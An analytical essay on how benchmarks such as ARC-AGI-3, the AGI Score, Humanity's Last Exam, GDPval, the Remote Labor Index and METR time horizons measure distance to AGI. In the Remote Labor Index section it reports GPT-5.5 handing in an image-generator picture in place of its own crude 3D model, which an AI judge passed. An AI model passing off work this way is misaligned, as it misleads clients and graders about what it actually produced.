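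In its December announcement, ARC Prize argued that AI could now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody had stated them formally. Its examples were OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. It said these proofs drew on the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests: setting goals, planning, memory and exploration.

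GPT-5.6 Sol complicates this account because it solved an open mathematical problem but officially scored 7.8%. Either the score badly understated abilities that mathematics and the games share, or a model can do original mathematics without being good at what the games measure. OpenAI's experiment favours the first explanation, though even with better settings Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games.

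Invention will be harder to score than a puzzle or a game. An ARC puzzle has one correct answer, and a game has a winning state that a program can detect. A new idea may be valuable for reasons the designers did not anticipate, and a program cannot easily determine whether it is new. Using human judges would make the score depend partly on their opinions. If ARC Prize chooses only inventions that a program can check, it may end up with another set of formal problems, which AI is already good at. It will also need a new kind of human baseline for tasks that few people can do.

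### What the launch score said about distance

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, every model scored below 1%, and 162 days later it published Astra's score of 99.9%. In March, The Decoder reported the creators' view that the low scores showed how far AI was from human-like adaptability. The launch score was almost useless for predicting how long models would take to reach human-level scores on these games. GPT-3 also scored near zero on ARC-AGI-1, and more than four years passed before a model approached human level there.

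Watching the trend would not have helped much either. Scores were no higher in May than in March, so anyone extrapolating from those two months would have predicted little or no progress, but the best official score was 30.2% by the end of July.

The scoring formula partly explains why the change was so sudden. A model that finished every level of every game but took five times as many actions as the human baseline would score only 4%, because ARC Prize squares the ratio of human to model actions. If it needed six times as many, it would score zero, because ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human number. A low-scoring model could therefore improve a great deal and gain only a few points.

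The nearly binary pattern that ARC Prize found has a similar effect. A model that almost understands a game may finish none of the later levels, which count most toward the score, while a model that understands it slightly better may finish all of them about as efficiently as a person. If many games require a similar level of ability, a modest improvement can raise the score on most of them at once.

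The launch score showed that something was missing. The best score with the standard harness rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in December, so later models could do things that the March models could not under the same conditions. But the launch score could not show whether the missing part would take months or years to build, or whether some of it was already available as a setting in a company's API.

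ARC Prize could use ARC-AGI-4 to test how well it judges the distance left to AGI. Along with the first scores, it could publish a date by which it expects a model to reach human level on the benchmark. Later results would show how accurate that prediction was.

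## Cognitive test batteries that express AGI as a percentage

Some benchmark designers think psychologists have already identified most of what makes up general intelligence. If they are right, a tester can check which of those abilities a model has and treat the missing share as the distance to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues take this approach in *A Definition of AGI*. Their AGI Score runs from 0% to 100%, and they define a system that reaches 100% as AGI. A score on ARC-AGI, by contrast, cannot show what share of general intelligence an AI has, because Chollet left the range of possible tasks open.

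### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at repeating digits backwards are usually also good at keeping a running total, a psychologist may infer that both tasks depend on one ability, working memory.

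CHC theory organizes the findings of more than a century of such studies into three layers. The bottom layer contains over 80 narrow abilities, such as spotting the rule behind a pattern. The middle layer groups them into broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing. The top layer is a single general factor, called *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others. Since the late 1990s, publishers have used the theory as the basis for revising almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give one to one.

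The psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, has listed 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). They include smell, touch and bodily movement. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, leaves out the physical abilities and builds ten areas from the rest.

Borrowing an existing list makes cheating harder because, as Aguilera Briones points out, nobody can drop an area after seeing a model fail it without openly revising the definition. But CHC theory supplies only the list, so Hendrycks and colleagues had to choose the tests, pass marks and weights themselves.

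### The ten areas and their tests

Each area is worth 10 points out of 100. The table gives an example task from each, with the points that Hendrycks and colleagues awarded to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
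| Mathematics | Solve competition-level algebra problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after it has been rotated | 0 | 4 |
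| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Say quickly which of two numbers is larger | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The battery is a set of instructions for testers rather than a dataset. For many tasks, Hendrycks and colleagues name an existing benchmark and a pass mark. One point for reading depends on Winograd-style questions about which noun a pronoun refers to. For four points in reasoning, a model takes Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern test designed to measure human intelligence, once in pictures and once in words. On each version, it earns one point for beating half of people and two for reaching the 90th percentile. To earn the four points for not making things up, a model working without web search must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the factual questions in SimpleQA.

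The tests of long-term memory storage must take place in a new session, typically after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, so that a model can't pass because the information is still in the text it is working on.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may arrive at different totals. They advise graders to reword questions or use similar new ones in case companies have trained on the tests. That would catch memorised answers, but not the gains Spiesberger and colleagues got from training on reworded problems.

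The weights show that two groups of designers can value the same achievement very differently. Hendrycks and colleagues relate the ARC-AGI puzzles to induction, which is worth four points, and ARC-AGI-3 to adaptation, which is worth one. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on the ARC-AGI-3 games would therefore add little to its AGI Score.

### From 27% to 57%

Maths and reasoning accounted for 13 points of GPT-5's 30-point lead over GPT-4. At least 12 more came from working with images and sound, which the version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues assessed could not do at all. Neither model earned any points for storing long-term memories.

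In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. During the argument over Astra that September, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and another co-author of the definition, used a different test rather than a new score to answer Jensen Huang's claim that AGI had arrived. According to AGI Society, he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed ten tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

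Some evidence suggests Astra would still lose points for memory. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a commentary by a consultancy, notes that Astra lost what it had learned while playing ARC-AGI-3 when the run ended. But this observation covers only one benchmark and can't replace the 48-hour tests.

### Levels and profiles at Google DeepMind

In *Levels of AGI*, first published in 2023, Google DeepMind researchers tried to describe the distance to AGI with six levels instead of a percentage. The levels are no AI, emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. The framework also separates narrow systems from general ones, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes. AlphaGo could be superhuman at Go without being general.

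In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd explains that a competent AGI would beat the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an expert AGI would beat 90% of skilled people. A 2025 update of the framework still rated the best AI as emerging. Such broad levels avoid false precision, but a model can improve greatly without reaching the next level.

DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

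A tester would give the same private tasks, instructions and tools to an AI and to a large, representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. For each of ten cognitive faculties, the tester would then report the percentage of people the AI outperformed, without combining the ten percentiles into a total score.

Burnell and colleagues fault existing AGI benchmarks, including Hendrycks and colleagues' battery, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. But many of the tests their own framework needs do not exist yet. They say the available tests leave large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and the profiles they publish are of imaginary systems.

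Percentiles also don't measure how far a system falls below the worst human participant. A model with no lasting memory and one whose memory is slightly worse than that participant's would both outperform 0% of people.

Burnell and colleagues describe an AI above the human median on all ten faculties as able to match at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but such a system would be a stronger all-rounder than the typical person, because very few people would be above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real figure would be higher, but still well below half.

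### How to combine ten scores

Suppose a model scores 90% in nine areas and 0% in long-term memory storage. The arithmetic mean, which Hendrycks and colleagues use, is 81%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0% because one score is zero. A third rule is to report only the lowest score.

| Rule | Nine areas at 90%, one at 0% | All ten areas at 81% |
|---|---|---|
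| Arithmetic mean | 81% | 81% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 81% |
| Minimum | 0% | 81% |

The arithmetic mean treats the two models as equally close to AGI because it lets a strength in one area offset a weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a model could earn nine points for speed yet remember nothing from one session to the next, and doubts that anyone would call such a model generally intelligent.

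Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a replacement based on a family of averages:

score(*p*) = [(*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) ÷ *n*]<sup>1/*p*</sup>

Here *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub> are the scores in the separate areas, and *p* controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and as *p* approaches −∞, it approaches the lowest score. Fourati calculates the score for every *p* from −1 to 1 and averages the results. On this measure GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%.

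These figures depend on the number used to replace zero scores. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its true geometric mean would be zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with about a millionth of a full score, and reports a geometric mean of 16%. A replacement 100 times larger would also be negligible as a measure of ability, but it would raise the result to about 25%.

Fourati also notes that versions of GPT-5 scored roughly 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to GPT-5's 24% than to its arithmetic mean. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human abilities are different quantities, and there is no reason for them to match.

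Another drawback of rules that punish weaknesses is that one improvement can change the score dramatically. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0% to 30% and nothing else changed, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would jump from 0% to 54%. Fourati ran a similar simulation and took the large increase as a sign that fixing bottlenecks matters. That may be right, but nobody has shown that such a model would be halfway to AGI.

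Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total "could be misleading", and that a model with 90% overall and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, which is an argument against the average they chose. Yet they write in the abstract that the totals "concretely quantify" the gap that remains.

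A system with full marks in every area gets 100% under any of the averaging rules, so the criticism of the average does not affect the definition of AGI. But it undermines the claim that GPT-5 was 57% of the way there, because that figure depends on which average the tester picks.

### Whether a theory about people fits machines

Factor analysis identifies abilities from differences between people, so it barely detects those that every healthy adult has to about the same degree. A machine may lack some of these abilities, such as knowing that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a sofa.

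Hendrycks and colleagues fill some of these gaps with tests of their own. They check whether a model can tell that a video shows something physically impossible. They also award points for generating images, which people cannot do directly, because they consider it part of general intelligence "in the modern era". These additions are sensible, but they rest on the designers' judgement rather than on a century of psychological research.

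Tests designed for people can also measure the wrong thing in a machine. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and Laura Hiscott (2025) report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points better on Raven's matrices when the puzzles were in words instead of pictures. They conclude that the models' remaining trouble with such puzzles is probably due to poor vision, not poor reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues limit the problem by testing both versions, but poor vision can still lower a model's scores in several areas at once, including reasoning, working memory and speed, so that one fault looks like many missing abilities.

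The disagreement over memory is deeper. CHC theory separates short-term from long-term memory because people's memories work that way. Burnell and colleagues think this division may not suit AI, so they would test only how well a system keeps track of information over time. They would also test the whole system, including its built-in tools, although they worry that this is like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

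Hendrycks and colleagues turn off external tools for the memory tests. They call feeding a model a huge amount of text on every task a "capability contortion", a way of using one strength to hide a weakness. They argue that it is expensive and fails on work that needs weeks of accumulated context. If it does fail there, a long enough test will expose the problem without any rule about tools. But if a model with good notes could recall as much of a month's work as a human colleague could, it would be hard to say it lacks memory just because its memory works differently.

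Both groups defend their use of human psychology as a starting point. Hendrycks and colleagues say people are the only existing example of general intelligence, and they refer readers to published criticisms of CHC theory. Burnell and colleagues expect that some human abilities will prove irrelevant to AI and that AI will have abilities missing from their list. Neither group shows that its list of abilities is complete, as it must be to express AGI as a percentage.

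### Whether the weights can be defended

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten areas equally to reflect "agnosticism" about which abilities matter most. They give reasoning no extra weight because the link between reasoning and other abilities in people may not hold for AI.

Equal weights are reasonable if the designer doesn't know which areas matter most, but the score still depends on how the designer divides the list. Reading, vision and hearing take up three of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten areas, while Burnell and colleagues put the perception of text, images and sound into one faculty. Hendrycks and colleagues also give speed 10 points. Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and they recommend measuring it separately.

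The weights within each area are also open to question. Transcribing speech is worth four points, as much as deduction, planning and adaptation combined. Producing a natural-sounding voice is worth two points, twice as much as planning.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC theory but uses very different weights. It gives half of its generality score to cognitive abilities and half to sensing and movement, on the grounds that the body is central to human thought. A system with perfect cognitive scores and no sensorimotor ability would get 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues would not penalize the system for lacking a body, since they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors".

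They acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. It would be fairer to recalculate the total under many plausible sets of weights and publish the range, which is easy to do with their ten published scores.

### Whether equal steps are equally hard

Khoja and Hiscott sorted GPT-5's 43 missing points by the kind of progress needed to gain them. They thought ordinary research and engineering would probably be enough for 33 of the points, including those for vision, hearing, speed and hallucination. They thought the other 10, for long-term memory storage, would need a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. Since some points are harder to gain than others in their view, the article's claim that AI was "already halfway to AGI" doesn't mean that half the work was done.

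The pass marks also hide progress. To earn the two points for visual reasoning, a model must score more than 80% on each of five benchmarks, including SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning. On part of SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, compared with 88.9% for people. GPT-5 still got no points for visual reasoning, the same as GPT-4. A slightly better model could gain both points at once, much as scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply once models understood the games.

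In October 2025, Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When his article with Hiscott later appeared on another site, he added that newer models had made him more confident. The 95% threshold is more informative than 90% would have been, because a model could reach 90% without storing any long-term memories but would need more than half of the points for storing them to pass 95%.

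## Expert exams and paid work as measures of distance

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a machine with one well-educated adult. Other designers test machines with exam questions that most educated adults could not answer, or with jobs that somebody would pay for. If only people with years of training can answer a question, a machine that answers it seems to have matched them. If AGI means outperforming people at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's charter defines it, the share of paid work a machine can do looks like a direct measure of progress.

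### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Leading models were already scoring over 90% on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) present the exam as the last academic test of its kind that AI will need. It is closed-ended, meaning every question has a known, short answer that a program can check.

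Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in hummingbirds supports. Another is which syllables in a verse of Psalm 104 end in a consonant, according to recent research on how medieval readers pronounced Biblical Hebrew.

Before a contributor could submit a question, software tested it on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored and improved these, and the organisers chose 2,500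 for the public exam. The organisers also kept a private set to detect models that had trained on the public one.

At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. The best result was 13.4%, from OpenAI's o3-mini, which was tested only on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues say these results highlight "a significant gap" between the models and human experts, but they also say the low scores are "partially by design".

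### What happens when designers keep only the failures

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. A designer makes a new test from the 100 it got wrong, so the model scores 0% on that test. If its successor answers half of those 100 correctly and still gets the other 900 right, the score rises from 0% to 50% on the new test, but only from 90% to 95% on all 1,000 questions.

Now suppose the first model had answered only 100 of the 1,000 questions correctly. The new test would contain the other 900. If a successor answered half of those correctly, the score on the new test would again rise from 0% to 50%, but the score on all 1,000 questions would rise from 10% to 55%.

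| | Score on the new test | Score on all 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| First model answers 900 | 0%, then 50% | 90%, then 95% |
| First model answers 100 | 0%, then 50% | 10%, then 55% |

The test scores are identical in the two cases, so they cannot show how much of the subject is left. Estimating that requires knowing how many questions the designer threw away. Humanity's Last Exam provides a rough indication, because models gave enough right answers to disqualify the question in about four out of five attempts. These attempts are not a fair sample of expert knowledge, since contributors were trying to write hard questions and could revise the ones that failed. But the figure suggests that models could already answer much of what experts asked them.

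Filtering is still useful because it delays saturation. The questions it selected also seem to have been hard for that whole generation of models. Grok 2, which the organisers had not used as a filter, scored 3.0%, about the same as GPT-4o.

Scores near zero also partly reflect luck. A model that answers a question correctly half the time may miss it during screening and get it right during the exam, which would raise its score without any improvement in the model. Phan and colleagues therefore warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

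### Errors in the answer key

The filter is also more likely to pass questions whose official answers are wrong, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. If 2% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer, nearly all 1,400 would have passed the filter, making up almost 11% of the 13,000 questions that went to human reviewers. Those reviewers did not have to check a solution fully if doing so would take more than five minutes.

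In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse concluded that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Phan and colleagues ran their own audits, in which several experts examined each sampled question and the question's author could reply. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public exam, and with about 18% of a sample from biology, chemistry and health. They found that counting every question that any reviewer objected to would have raised the 18% to 25%, closer to FutureHouse's figure.

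An official answer can be right even when an expert disputes it. In several cases one reviewer knew of a crucial source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. But if every disputed answer were wrong, a perfect model would score only about 85%. The organisers have promised a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, to deal with such errors.

### What a high exam score would mean

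Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% on *Humanity's Last Exam* by the end of 2025. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the exam's rankings on the site of the testing firm Artificial Analysis with 55.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%. Scores from different sources are often not comparable. The video-call company Zoom complains on its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* that people confuse results for the full exam with results for the text-only questions, and that many leaderboards leave out models that use tools such as web search.

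Phan and colleagues say that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities" or AGI. This disclaimer is clear, but the paper's contact address, which begins with "agibenchmark", still links the exam to AGI.

Chollet's argument about chess supports the disclaimer, because a model may have learned its hummingbird anatomy from an enormous amount of text. The organisers tried to limit this by removing questions that a web search easily answered, and some of the remaining questions draw on contributors' own laboratory experience. A high score therefore probably takes more than looking things up, but it is still weak evidence of how a model would handle a problem with no known answer.

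A low score is also hard to interpret. The exam measures a model against the combined knowledge of almost 1,000 specialists, very few of whom could answer both the hummingbird question and the Hebrew one. A model that scored 10% might still know more than any one person. If AGI is defined as requiring only the abilities of a well-educated adult, the missing 90% would not measure the distance to it.

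### GDPval and professional tasks

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from paid work instead of academic subjects. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay, 44 in all, from social workers to film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote for a possible client. A typical expert would need about seven hours per task.

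Experts graded the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public by comparing pieces of work from their own occupation without knowing which came from a person. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally identified itself by name. Pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time.

The main score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work was at least as good as the human's. Claude Opus 4.1 led at launch with 47.6%, and Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that the best models were approaching industry experts in quality. But a score of 50% is slightly below parity, because ties count in the AI's favour. If two equally good workers tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of the comparisons and score 57%.

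*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, reports that by February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had won or tied 74% of its comparisons. It won 60% and tied 14%, which puts it well past parity on these tasks.

Artificial Analysis, a different organisation, runs a version that covers more recent models. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. These are Elo ratings, which come from chess and reflect results against other players. Brand and Burnham explain that an earlier edition compared models only with one another and used a language model as the judge. Such ratings can still rank models that have passed the human baseline, but they do not show where that baseline is.

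### The Remote Labor Index and freelance projects

The organisations behind Humanity's Last Exam also built a test of paid work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gathered 240 projects, mostly by paying freelancers for samples of work they had already done. The projects cover 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, a freelancing website. Each comes with a brief, any input files and the professional's finished work. For one of the longest, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds from photographs. On average, a project took 28.9 hours and cost $633.

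Three graders compare the AI's work with the professional's, knowing which is which. They decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version and whether it meets the brief as well as the professional's does. The best system at launch, an agent called Manus, passed on six projects, or 2.5%.

Graders who know which work came from a machine may be biased against it, but most failures were too obvious for this to matter much. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and about 18% of the AI submissions had corrupted files. Graders spent an average of only 11.4 minutes per project. Two of the paper's authors rechecked 50 projects and found no AI work that graders had wrongly rejected.

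Mazeika and colleagues explain why such a test might be evidence of general intelligence. The electronic calculator replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, but those people learned other jobs, which the calculator could not do. An AI that automated all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have many of the general skills people use to learn new jobs. The argument depends heavily on the condition about overfitting, because labs can buy thousands of practice tasks modelled on office work. An AI might reach a high score by training on each kind of job separately and still be unable to learn a new one.

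### Why the two tests disagreed in 2025

Both tests appeared in autumn 2025. A reader of the GDPval paper could conclude that AI was close to doing professional work, while Mazeika and colleagues concluded that most economically valuable remote work was still "far beyond" what AI could do. GPT-5 was evaluated on both tests, so the difference did not come from testing different models.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
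|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Experts wrote them | Freelancers had completed most of them for pay |
| Typical product | Documents and spreadsheets | Designs, animations and 3D models |
| Average time for a professional | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Graders know which work is human | No | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best later score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

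Models probably do better on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index mainly because the two contain different kinds of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models are good at. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of visual and audio work, and models often could not check whether their own designs looked right. Their successes were often in audio editing, simple images, reports or code for interactive charts.

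The selection of projects widened the difference. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many such projects, so including them "would not provide much information". This filter was milder than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, because they did not remove individual projects that models could complete, but it still means that 2.5% underestimates the share of freelance work AI could do.

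According to Brand and Burnham, the Remote Labor Index also initially gave models only one hour per project and little of the software they needed. These limits explain only part of the low scores, because Claude Opus 4.5 still scored just 4% after the organisers extended the time and installed more programs.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* offers another explanation, that GDPval's instructions were detailed while the freelance briefs were less explicit. This may have contributed, but Brand and Burnham found that both tests supply all the information a worker needs. Project length is not a convincing explanation either. Models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks, but later Remote Labor Index results show no such decline.

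How much paid work AI can do depends on how much of the economy consists of each kind of work. Neither test measures that, so averaging the two scores would not answer the question. GDPval covers 44 of the 831 occupations for which its designers calculated total wages, and it leaves out physical work entirely.

### Faster progress and stricter tests in 2026

Claude Fable 5 raised the top score on the Remote Labor Index to 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported an earlier top score of 16.1%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that US export controls had interrupted the test, and graders had judged only 218 of the 240 projects.

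The Center for AI Safety's claim that the trend "directly captures" how quickly AI is automating remote work is too strong, because the test conditions improved along with the models. Each model now had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised its work until it was good enough or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. Running an older model under the new conditions would show how much of the rise came from the change in conditions.

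The Center also tried replacing its human graders with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match human grades on older models, then used it on two new ones. The judge ranked the two correctly but passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, almost three times the human figure. In a bathroom design project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its own crude 3D model. A grader had to open the model to notice. The Center concluded that an AI judge can track relative progress but cannot replace people for measuring absolute ability.

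Newer tests can still produce very low scores. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives models 50 tax assignments with 1,789 files, in which they must spot problems the client has overlooked. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, which almost completed ARC-AGI-3, passes 4.8%. To pass, a model has to earn 95% of the marks, so one that consistently earned 90% would score zero. A strict pass mark makes sense for tax work, where one mistake can be expensive, but it makes the remaining distance look larger than a lower mark would. Surge AI sells training data to labs, so it benefits when a test reveals weaknesses.

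### Unclear goals, long projects and responsibility

Workers often first have to find out what somebody wants. GDPval mostly skips this step by putting the full context in the request. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and tested how much it matters by cutting the instructions to 42% of their original length on average. GPT-5 did worse, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, and its instructions to the AI include "Do not ask any questions".

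Brand and Burnham describe one attempt to make the setting more realistic. APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, sets banking, consulting and legal tasks and hides the relevant files among unrelated ones. But each task still consists of a single request and a single reply. The top score in February 2026 was 30%.

Some tasks in both OpenAI's test and the Remote Labor Index would take a person weeks, but the worker gets everything at the start and hands in everything at the end. A manager who runs a project for a year also has to notice when the plan stops working, keep colleagues informed and remember why the team made earlier decisions. The Remote Labor Index excludes teamwork and open-ended contracts, and Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI with a perfect score might still be worse than people at that work.

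Neither test follows the work after delivery. The Remote Labor Index excludes search-engine optimisation because nobody can judge the results immediately. This gap matters most for rare, serious mistakes. When GPT-5 lost a comparison on GDPval, experts rated its work as catastrophic about 3% of the time, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud, which amounts to nearly 2% of everything it produced. A person who made such a mistake in one assignment out of 55 would probably lose the job, even if the rest of the work was very good.

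Somebody therefore has to check the AI's work, and checking is slow. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that GPT-5 finished tasks 90 times faster than experts. Once they included the time an expert would need to review each piece of work and redo those that were worse than an expert's, the process was only 1.12 times faster than having the expert do everything. This figure probably understates the benefit, since experts considered many of the worse pieces usable, but it also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes.

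Brand and Burnham expect high scores on these tests to change jobs without fully automating them, because people would spend less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* makes a related criticism, that models passed GDPval's human baseline soon after its release while AI's effect on the economy stayed small. Patwardhan and colleagues had anticipated such a delay, pointing out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, and they built GDPval to measure what AI could do before businesses adopted it. Slow adoption could explain why high scores came with a small economic effect, but the benchmark may also leave out the hardest parts of people's jobs.

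## Turning benchmark trends into dates for AGI

A percentage score is a poor basis for a long-range forecast because it stops at 100%. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, is nearly perfect, so a better model could score only slightly higher. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* adds that nobody can forecast the test scores of the AIs of 2035, because nobody has built tests hard enough to challenge them. To put a date on AGI, a forecaster needs a scale with no upper limit and an argument for where AGI lies on it.

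### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first finds out how long the tasks take people. The set it released in January 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. If METR has no successful attempt at a task, a researcher estimates its length.

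A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to its successes and failures. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is equivalent to:

probability of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)<sup>*β*</sup>]

Here *t* is the length of the task, and METR chooses *h* and *β* for each model so that the curve fits that model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and *β* is 1, the model should complete 67% of 8-hour tasks and 33% of 32-hour ones. It should complete 80% of 4-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 4 hours.

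A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, and models usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, some of which a model is much more likely to complete than others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

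### From a doubling time to a date

On a graph with a logarithmic scale, the horizons of the best models form a roughly straight line, which means that they double at regular intervals. METR's 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months for the period from 2019 to 2025. If the trend continues, the time needed to reach a longer horizon is:

time = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

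METR counts a work month as 167 hours, and a work year is about 2,000. The table applies the formula to two starting points.

| Current horizon | Target | Doublings | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | Work month | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| 16 hours | Work year | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| 40 hours | Work month | 2.1 | 8 months | 14 months |
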